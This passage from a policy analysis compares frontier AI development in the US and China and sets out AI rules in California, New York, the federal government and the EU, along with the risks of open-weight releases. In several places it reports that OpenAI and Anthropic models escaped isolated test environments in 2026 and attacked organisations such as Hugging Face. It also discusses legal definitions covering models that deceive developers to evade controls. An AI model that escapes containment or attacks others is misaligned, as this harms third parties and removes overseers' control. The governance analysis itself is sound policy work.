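| Year | Notable models, United States | Notable models, China |
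|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 | 15 |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 |

*What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, by Data Party THU, lists only eight models from democracies other than the United States, with five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. The Chinese company Alibaba alone released 11. The summary lists 31 models from China, so the counts are slightly rough. It also includes a combined 38 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have their headquarters in California.

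Many notable models were never the best in the world. To identify those that were, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of ability into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that American developers have built every frontier model on that index since 2023. The main complication is that Google DeepMind is based in London. Epoch AI must be counting DeepMind's Gemini models as American, yet the data published with its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* list DeepMind under the United Kingdom. The British parliament could therefore make rules for some of the people who build frontier models, although their parent company is in California.

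Investment is even more concentrated. The Next Web puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, including $218 billion in California, and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out Chinese state spending, so the real difference is probably smaller. The evidence on computing power is thinner. According to United Nations University, the world's AI computing capacity is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and the United States has over ten times as many data centres as any other country, though this count doesn't account for their size.

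Developers in the United States build nearly all frontier models, mostly in California. Other democracies matter more as suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines. The concentration of development in the United States may not last. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

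### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* describes a closer race. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7% in March 2026.

These accounts differ on whether China ever drew level, presumably because they use different tests. They differ less on the size of the gap than they seem to, because a lead of a few per cent can represent several months of work. The best score on Epoch AI's index was a little above 150 at the end of 2025, and Epoch finds that it rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, seven months is about eight points, or roughly 5% of the score.

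An average since 2023 may also understate how close the race has become. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it ranked third on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies choose which results to publish, so the outside ranking is better evidence.

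The lead of closed models over open-weight ones is separate from the American lead over China, though the two are easily confused. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months; its earlier estimate was three. This gap doesn't measure the distance between the two countries, because American companies have also published weights and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed. A regulator needs the open-weight figure to estimate when anyone will be able to download a dangerous capability, and the figure for China to estimate when Chinese developers will have it.

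Neither figure is precise. Epoch also gives the four-month lag of open-weight models as eight points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at the frontier's usual pace. Progress comes in jumps, so the gap will look different just after a big release than just before it.

### From concentration to central importance

The argument that a law passed in Sacramento should matter to someone in Nairobi has four premises. New dangers appear first in the most capable models. Very few legislatures can regulate the companies that build those models. Developers further behind partly copy the leaders, so what happens at the frontier affects what they build later. And those few legislatures are willing to act. If all four premises are true, those legislatures have more influence over dangerous AI than any others in the world.

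New dangers do mostly appear first in frontier models. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first had to break out of an isolated test environment, which much weaker models could not have done. But a danger that first appears in a frontier model may do most of its harm through a later model that is behind the frontier. Suppose a closed model can plan an attack on a power grid, but its safeguards stop most people from using it that way. Four months later, an open-weight model with the same ability is released, and someone removes its safeguards. The second model is behind the frontier, but it may well be the one that causes a blackout. California's legislature acknowledged something similar when it wrote that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may also pose catastrophic risks in future.

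How much of the frontier American legislatures can reach depends on how strictly it is defined. If the frontier is only the single best model at any time, American law reaches all of it. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed eight examples of frontier models in March 2025, and three came from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. If a model a few months behind the best is already dangerous, the wider definition is the one that matters for safety, and American legislatures reach only part of the frontier.

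The claim about copying is harder to test. Followers read the leaders' research and can distil their models, but how much of China's progress this explains is disputed. One would expect a steady gap of several months whether Chinese developers were copying or doing their own research with fewer chips. Those that do copy may not copy a model's safety training, since a company that distils a model can discard the examples in which the model refused to help. A rule that makes the original model safer may therefore not make the copy safer, though a rule that delays the original will probably delay the copy too.

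Legislatures also copy one another, which is easier to see. New York brought its law closer to California's, and a bill in Utah used the same threshold of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues hoped for this kind of influence, writing that California's governance could set an example "with worldwide impact", but so far the clearest imitators are other American states.

### What California and New York require

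California was the first state to pass a law on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked experts for advice. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies publish what they do about safety, employees can report problems and the state collects information about accidents.

SB 53 followed in September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every such developer must publish basic information about a new model by its release, report serious incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it,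 and publish summaries of the results for each new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because the July attack began inside a company's own tests.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form. This is a test of marginal risk, although the text doesn't use that phrase. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it doesn't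 cover the automated drone army that worries Amodei.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it requires faster reporting and is somewhat harsher. Companies must disclose incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The same article quotes the act as covering models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York and says it takes effect in January 2027. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) lists the penalties. A 2026 amendment narrowed the group of companies with the heaviest duties by defining it by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the new threshold at $500 million,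 the same as California's.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

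California asks large companies to explain how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. Illinois may go further. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators there were considering annual third-party audits.

SB 53 also gives no official the power to stop a release. A large developer writes a framework, decides what level of risk is acceptable and releases the model when it is ready. The state can fine the developer for breaking its own commitments, which gives the developer a reason to keep them vague. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the heaviest duties. Amodei's June proposal would go much further by letting the government block a model that failed its tests.

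The definition of a reportable incident has gaps too. If a model escapes control or someone steals its weights, the developer has to report it only if somebody is hurt or the damage reaches the catastrophic level. The developer also has to file a report if a model deceives it to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify, but a company's lawyers could argue that it doesn't.

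California nevertheless sued OpenAI over that attack in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He sued under a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations, but the suit is good evidence that California is willing to act, because the state has a lot of money at stake. Money from AI has helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, and about half of this year's AI venture capital in California is linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

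Residents of other countries get information from these laws without having voted for them. The frameworks and the summaries of test results are public, so a regulator in Nairobi can read them as easily as one in Sacramento. The regulator in Nairobi can't read the incident reports, which SB 53 exempts from California's public records law, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

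### The federal government and the states

The federal government has mostly tried to prevent states from regulating AI, but has not yet succeeded in law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

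Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. A president can tell federal lawyers to sue a state but can't repeal its law. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, has made this objection at each step. If he is right, the state laws stand until a court finds that they conflict with federal law or the Constitution, or until Congress overrides them.

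Pressure can weaken or stop state laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law much like California's. The White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to bring the bill back.

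The administration's own safety measure is voluntary. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in September 2026 under which the companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). SB 53 doesn't require an external auditor, but nobody can take a company to court for ignoring the accord. In November the Justice Department announced another task force, on what the administration calls super intelligence. It will coordinate prosecutions for misuse, absorb the work of the task force on state laws, and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

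Congress has been moving towards a compromise. A bipartisan House draft would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring state laws on model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. More than 200 state legislators objected to such a freeze. In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. After the July attack, members of both parties also proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

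The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for all of this. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. Trahan has since proposed that the FRONTIER Act override only state laws that are weaker than it. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

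If Congress passed such a law with a ten-day deadline for reporting incidents, that deadline would replace California's 15 days but not New York's 72 hours. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster reports but weaker audits than the federal law, because somebody would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective overall.

There is more agreement about who should handle which risks than the fight suggests. The National Governors Association, which includes both parties, wants the federal government to oversee risks of national and international scope and the states to keep their powers over consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that even Fiefia told a panel in December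 that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is close to the all-affected principle. A voter in Ohio has no more say over California's laws than a student in Jakarta does, but the Ohioan can vote for members of Congress. The argument for leaving these risks to Congress is much weaker, though, while Congress isn't addressing them.

American legislatures have been willing to require companies to explain their practices, but not yet to block a model's release. Whether they should go further depends partly on how much that would reduce American developers' lead.

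### How much time a lead can pay for

Suppose American developers are four months ahead of Chinese ones, and a new US law requires them to test each model for three months before releasing it. Their models would then come out three months later, leaving them one month ahead.

This loss happens only once if the engineers keep working on the next model while evaluators test the current one. The next model will also be three months late, but the lead will stay at one month. If the law made them stop work during each test, a second test would delay them another three months and leave them two months behind.

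A general slowdown uses up the lead gradually. If American developers work at 75% of their rivals' pace, they make nine months of progress in a year while their rivals make 12. They lose three months of lead a year, so a four-month lead lasts 16 months. A lead of L months lasts L / (1 − r) months, where r is the leader's pace as a fraction of the rivals'. The table uses the shortest, average and longest leads in Epoch's estimate.

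| Lead at the start | Lead left after one three-month delay | Time until the lead is gone at 75% of rivals' pace | Time until the lead is gone at 90% of rivals' pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 months | 40 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 28 months | 70 months |
| 14 months | 11 months | 56 months | 140 months |

This is why Amodei wants a longer lead before democracies slow down. But the calculation assumes that the rivals' pace doesn't depend on the leader's. If rivals learn by distilling the leader's models, they slow down when the leader does. Suppose half of their progress comes from copying. When the leader drops to 75% of its old pace, that half slows equally, and the rivals make 10.5 months of progress a year instead of 12. The lead then shrinks by only 1.5 months a year, so a four-month lead lasts 32 months. Copying also gets harder as the rivals catch up, because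 there is less left to copy.

If distillation explains much of China's progress, there is less reason to worry about an American slowdown, because it would slow Chinese developers too. If the protection against distillation that Anthropic wants worked, Chinese developers would probably progress more slowly at first. But their progress would also depend less on the American pace, so a later American slowdown would shrink the American lead faster.

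The calculation also leaves out adoption, the other kind of lead that Bauschard describes. Suppose a hospital in Ohio takes two years to approve a new model and one in Shenzhen takes six months. Even if Chinese models are seven months behind, the hospital in Shenzhen will be using the more advanced model. China already leads in installing industrial robots, according to Stanford HAI. A three-month delay before release would narrow the lead and hold up American users, but for many of them it would be a small part of the wait.

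### Whether regulation helps China

The usual objection to American rules is that American companies must spend time and money following them while Chinese companies don't, which shrinks the American lead over China. Trump made this argument forcefully when he rejected Amodei's call to slow down. Industry groups tend to make a milder version. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, welcomed the White House framework because it stressed "the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership". His main complaint is that companies have to follow different rules in every state, which he says burdens small businesses most.

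His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. It also covers state AI laws in general, and most of the 131 enacted in 2025 have nothing to do with frontier models. The article gives no estimate of what SB 53 costs an AI company.

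SB 53 probably slows developers very little, because a company may publish the required information on the day it releases a model. In the calculation above, the delay would be close to zero. California's legislature also noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law made this mandatory and the reporting more consistent. Small companies are exempt from the heaviest duties, which addresses much of Schruers's concern, at least for frontier models.

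The timing doesn't fit the objection well either. DeepSeek-R1 caught up with the best American model in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53. America had hardly any rules for frontier models at the time, so rules can't have cost it the lead. After the law passed, California still attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports. This is weak evidence about stricter laws, because investors may simply have noticed that SB 53 requires little. But it is evidence against the idea that any regulation at all drives the industry away.

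Accidents also slow companies down and cost them money. OpenAI's home state has sued it over the Hugging Face attack, and the company says it is now investing significantly more in safeguards. Following rules that required it to isolate its tests properly might have been cheaper. Chinese developers have their own rules to follow, some of which are stricter about content than anything in American law.

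The objection is much stronger against laws that nobody has passed yet. If Congress required three months of testing before every release, a four-month American lead would shrink to one. That may still be worthwhile, because a lead that developers never use for testing makes their models no safer, though it may have military or commercial value. But the lead changes from year to year, and statutes are slow to amend. If Congress wrote three months into law and the lead then fell to two, American models would reach the public after equally capable Chinese ones, and the tests would delay American companies without preventing the danger. Congress could let a regulator shorten the tests when rivals are close, but companies would then do less testing when competition was most intense.

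## The European Union's rules for models made anywhere

The European Union (EU) has about 450 million fairly rich consumers but hardly any frontier developers, so its rules for frontier models apply mostly to foreign companies. The elected European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted these rules in 2024 as part of the AI Act. The Act can set conditions on offering a model to Europeans, but it cannot forbid a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou to build one.

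### A Chinese model under the Act

Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a new model on a website that Europeans can use. It charges nothing and has no European office, but it hopes some users will later pay for its cloud service. The company would have duties under the EU's AI Act, which covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this includes supplying a model free of charge in the course of business.

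The Hangzhou company's duties depend mainly on how much computing it used to train its model. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* sets a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's. Above that, the law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. Developers commonly estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of weights the model uses at a time and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it was trained on. If the Hangzhou model uses 50 billion weights and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the company could still try to show that the model's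 abilities don't present such a risk.

A compute threshold can miss efficient models. DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek built R1, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet R1 briefly matched the best American model. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold, but it has to notice the model first. Chinese developers have fewer chips and therefore more reason to train efficiently, so this gap matters most for their models.

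Publishing the weights earns a company a partial exemption. Below the threshold, a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write technical documentation or appoint a European representative. artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of Article 53 withdraws the exemption from models with systemic risk. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duties, which work out as follows for a foreign company:

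| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation, and information for firms that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Testing the model and reducing systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure | No | Yes |

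The Hangzhou company would have to appoint its representative before publishing the model. Article 54 of the AI Act lists the representative's duties, which include giving the Commission's AI Office a copy of the mandate on request. A representative who believes the company is breaking the law must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Commission somebody in Europe to question, but the developer pays any fines for breaking the rules.

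Some of these duties work poorly for open-weight models, because once the weights are public the company can't change the copies and learns of an incident only if somebody reports it. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on how well the company assesses the risks before publication, and the Act doesn't require it to get permission to publish.

### Where enforcement works

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, while California's largest penalty is $1 million per violation. *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission,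 also lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned this power after the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

If the AI Office tests the Hangzhou model, finds that it can help someone attack a hospital and asks the company to withdraw it, the company's answer will probably depend on how much business it does in Europe. For example, *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Alibaba has a partnership with the German manufacturer Siemens, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models into its product software. A fine or a ban could cost Alibaba a lot of money. A company with no customers, staff or money in Europe could ignore a fine, because courts rarely collect regulatory penalties for foreign governments.

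If the authorities can't enforce the rules against the company itself, they may still be able to restrict its app through the app stores. Apple and Google run the main stores, and both have large European businesses. In December 2026 the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask the two companies how their stores stop users from downloading apps that make fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times article *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission could put similar pressure on them over other illegal apps.

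Cloud companies and websites that host weights are harder to deal with. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act gives duties to importers and distributors of AI systems, such as finished chatbots, but not of the underlying models. A website that only stores the Hangzhou weights therefore has no duties as a distributor, while a cloud company that sells Europeans a chatbot built on the model has its own duties. A firm that builds on the model can complain about the developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), though it has little reason to if the model is cheap and works well.

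Nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The Hangzhou company doesn't know who has its weights, and anyone intent on misusing them is unlikely to delete them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who alters a model becomes its new provider under the Act only in exceptional cases, so a student who retrains the model to refuse fewer requests would usually have no obligations under these rules.

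### Italy's action against DeepSeek

Italy used data protection law against DeepSeek in January 2025, before the rules for models applied. Its data protection authority had asked DeepSeek what it did with users' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets national authorities ban data processing, the authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Italy also blocked the app in app stores, according to Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată*.

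Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, found that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China, where the authorities have extensive rights to see it. In May 2025 she asked the company to meet the European rules on data transfers or withdraw its app. It did neither, Mediafax reports, so in June she too asked Apple and Google to remove it.

Both regulators managed to act against a company that wouldn't cooperate, but their legal argument covered only the app, not the model's weights. Someone in Milan who runs DeepSeek's model on her own computer sends no data to China, so their concern doesn't apply to her. Their actions gave app users more privacy but did nothing to stop a dangerous ability from spreading, which was never their purpose.

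### The Code of Practice and the first requests

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to help companies follow the Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign must still obey the Act, but they have less paperwork because the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code. The first signatories included 26 companies (Kroet, 2025).

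In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among its signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta did not sign and said the code set Europe "down the wrong path".

No Chinese developer is on the list, but Chinese companies may still be complying with the Act, since they can prove compliance in other ways. Huxiu suggests that committing to the European market could bring them into conflict with Chinese limits on exporting weights. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that could cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). If China adopts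 these controls, they may do more than the EU's rules to keep the largest Chinese models from being published in Europe.

The Commission treats Chinese companies as subject to the Act. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that Chinese companies were among them. The German news agency dpa, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), describes the requests to several Chinese firms as binding. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the safety questions and that the AI Office was studying their replies. If the Chinese developers answered in full, they cooperated more than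 DeepSeek did in Italy.

The Commission has since concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models escaped from tests during the summer and attacked other organisations. In early November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies do report incidents but sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

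OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

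The companies may argue that the Act exempts research, since the incidents happened during tests. But the Act also requires them to assess the risks that arise while they develop a model with systemic risk, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models they never release. If the Commission takes this view, it will be regulating what happens inside a laboratory in California. It has less right to do this than to set conditions on products sold in Paris, because neither the engineers nor their neighbours elect European lawmakers. However, a model that escapes from the laboratory can attack a European company even if no one in Europe can buy it. Under the all-affected principle, Europeans should therefore have some say in how such tests are run.

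The Commission may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Civil society groups and researchers complain in an open letter, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This problem affects cooperative companies as well as hostile ones, since an honest developer can misjudge its model.

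### Whether the rules will spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad without a treaty. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because that is simpler than making separate products, and other governments may then copy the rule. For example, Apple switched iPhones to USB-C worldwide after the EU required phones to charge through that port.

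In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford gives five conditions for companies to follow one market's rules worldwide. The market must be too valuable for companies to leave. Its regulators must have the expertise and powers to enforce their rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to treat Europe separately.

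The Act meets some of these conditions for closed models. Its rules are strict by international standards, and customers such as hospitals cannot leave Europe to buy a model elsewhere. The Commission's expertise is more doubtful, and Virkkunen says that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate. Europe's market is valuable, but Europeans also depend on the products they buy. According to Huxiu, European companies have been turning to Chinese models, partly because they are cheap and partly because American export controls briefly took an Anthropic model offline worldwide in June 2026. The Commission would find it hard to withdraw a model that thousands of European firms relied on.

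Whether companies treat Europe separately depends on what the rule requires. Suppose a developer makes €500 million a year in profit from Europe, and the tests the Act requires cost €50 million. It will run the tests, and its customers in Texas will benefit too, because they use the same model. But suppose the Commission demands changes that would take six months. The developer could release the model elsewhere at once and give up half a year of European profit, or €250 million. It would do that if delaying the release everywhere would cost more. Labels and filters are even easier to confine to Europe, because the company can switch them on only for European users.

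Large companies have held products back from Europe before. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for several months and blamed EU competition law. In 2024 Meta's licence for its image-processing Llama models barred companies based in the EU from using them. The AI Act's rules for models didn't yet apply, so these cases show only that companies are willing to leave Europe out. Such a clause costs a company little when it earns nothing from European downloads, and it doesn't physically stop anyone from downloading the weights. Withholding a model also doesn't protect Europeans from its misuse, because a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a French hospital.

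The evidence so far fits a weak Brussels effect. Most leading American developers have signed the code, and any testing they do for it covers the same models they sell in other countries. But several of them were publishing safety frameworks before the code existed, so it's hard to tell how much the EU changed their practices. Few governments have followed the EU's example on frontier models. Colorado has weakened its AI law, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027. Virkkunen expects that serious incidents will soon force countries that don't want to regulate AI to change their minds, but they would then be responding to the incidents more than to the European market.

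### American objections

The US government is the Act's most powerful critic. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said the United States would not accept foreign governments pressuring its technology companies. When the Commission confirmed the code that August, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). President Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

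Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and still operates in Europe, so the charge that the EU forces companies to sign is exaggerated. But the choice isn't entirely free, because a company that refuses still has to follow the AI Act and can expect closer scrutiny.

The Act's text doesn't single out American companies. Mistral AI has the same duties as OpenAI, and the Commission has questioned Chinese companies too. But American companies build nearly all frontier models, so any rule for such models will affect them most. The first formal proceedings would probably be against two American companies. That would be weak evidence of bias, because both companies disclosed the incidents themselves and California has already sued OpenAI over one.

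Vance's objection to foreign control is stronger. Americans didn't elect the European Parliament, yet its rules could change how American companies develop models that Americans use. But the United States is poorly placed to make this objection, because its own export controls affect Europeans who have no vote in American elections.

The EU and the United States also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax". The EU supports a plan led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Virkkunen wants Europe to have its own models, based on European values, so that it doesn't depend on American or Chinese ones. Amodei's coalition would require the EU and the United States to agree on common tests for models,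 but they currently disagree about whether such tests should be compulsory.

The disagreement is between American parties as well as between governments. Commission officials hope that the Democratic victory in the 2026 congressional elections will make a global agreement more likely, according to Uuk. Lori Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act is closer to the European rules than to the White House's voluntary accord. But Trump can veto it until his term ends in January 2029.

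## Publishing model weights: from Llama to Kimi K3

Neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. A company can make that decision for the whole world, and no court or later government can undo the release.

### What publication changes

The developer of a closed model can block criminals' accounts or switch the model off, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. The British government's AI Security Institute calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

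People who want to misuse a published model don't always need to remove its safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, but it complied after the testers tried again a few times.

Publication also gives everybody the same model. A chipmaker can supply Japan and refuse North Korea, but a hospital in Lyon, a start-up in Lagos and an army under sanctions can all download the same file. A licence can forbid some uses, but to enforce it the developer has to discover the breach and find a court that the user will obey.

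The same features make open weights useful. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, adapt it to its work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI adds that some safety research is possible only with access to the weights.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta did more than any other large American company to make open weights normal. It offered the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. That July it published Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it but forbade military use. Llama 3.1 405B followed a year later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on unusual machine-learning tasks and finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on them.

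In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers tied to the Chinese military had taken an early Llama model with 13 billion weights and trained it further to gather and process military intelligence. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science. They called the result ChatBIT and claimed that it beat some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured this or whether anyone was using it. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised. A few days later it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

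ChatBIT probably added little to China's military power. The researchers had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and Alibaba was already publishing models they could have used instead of Meta's. But Meta's ban on military use evidently did not stop them, so licence terms give a government little assurance that a foreign army won't use a published model.

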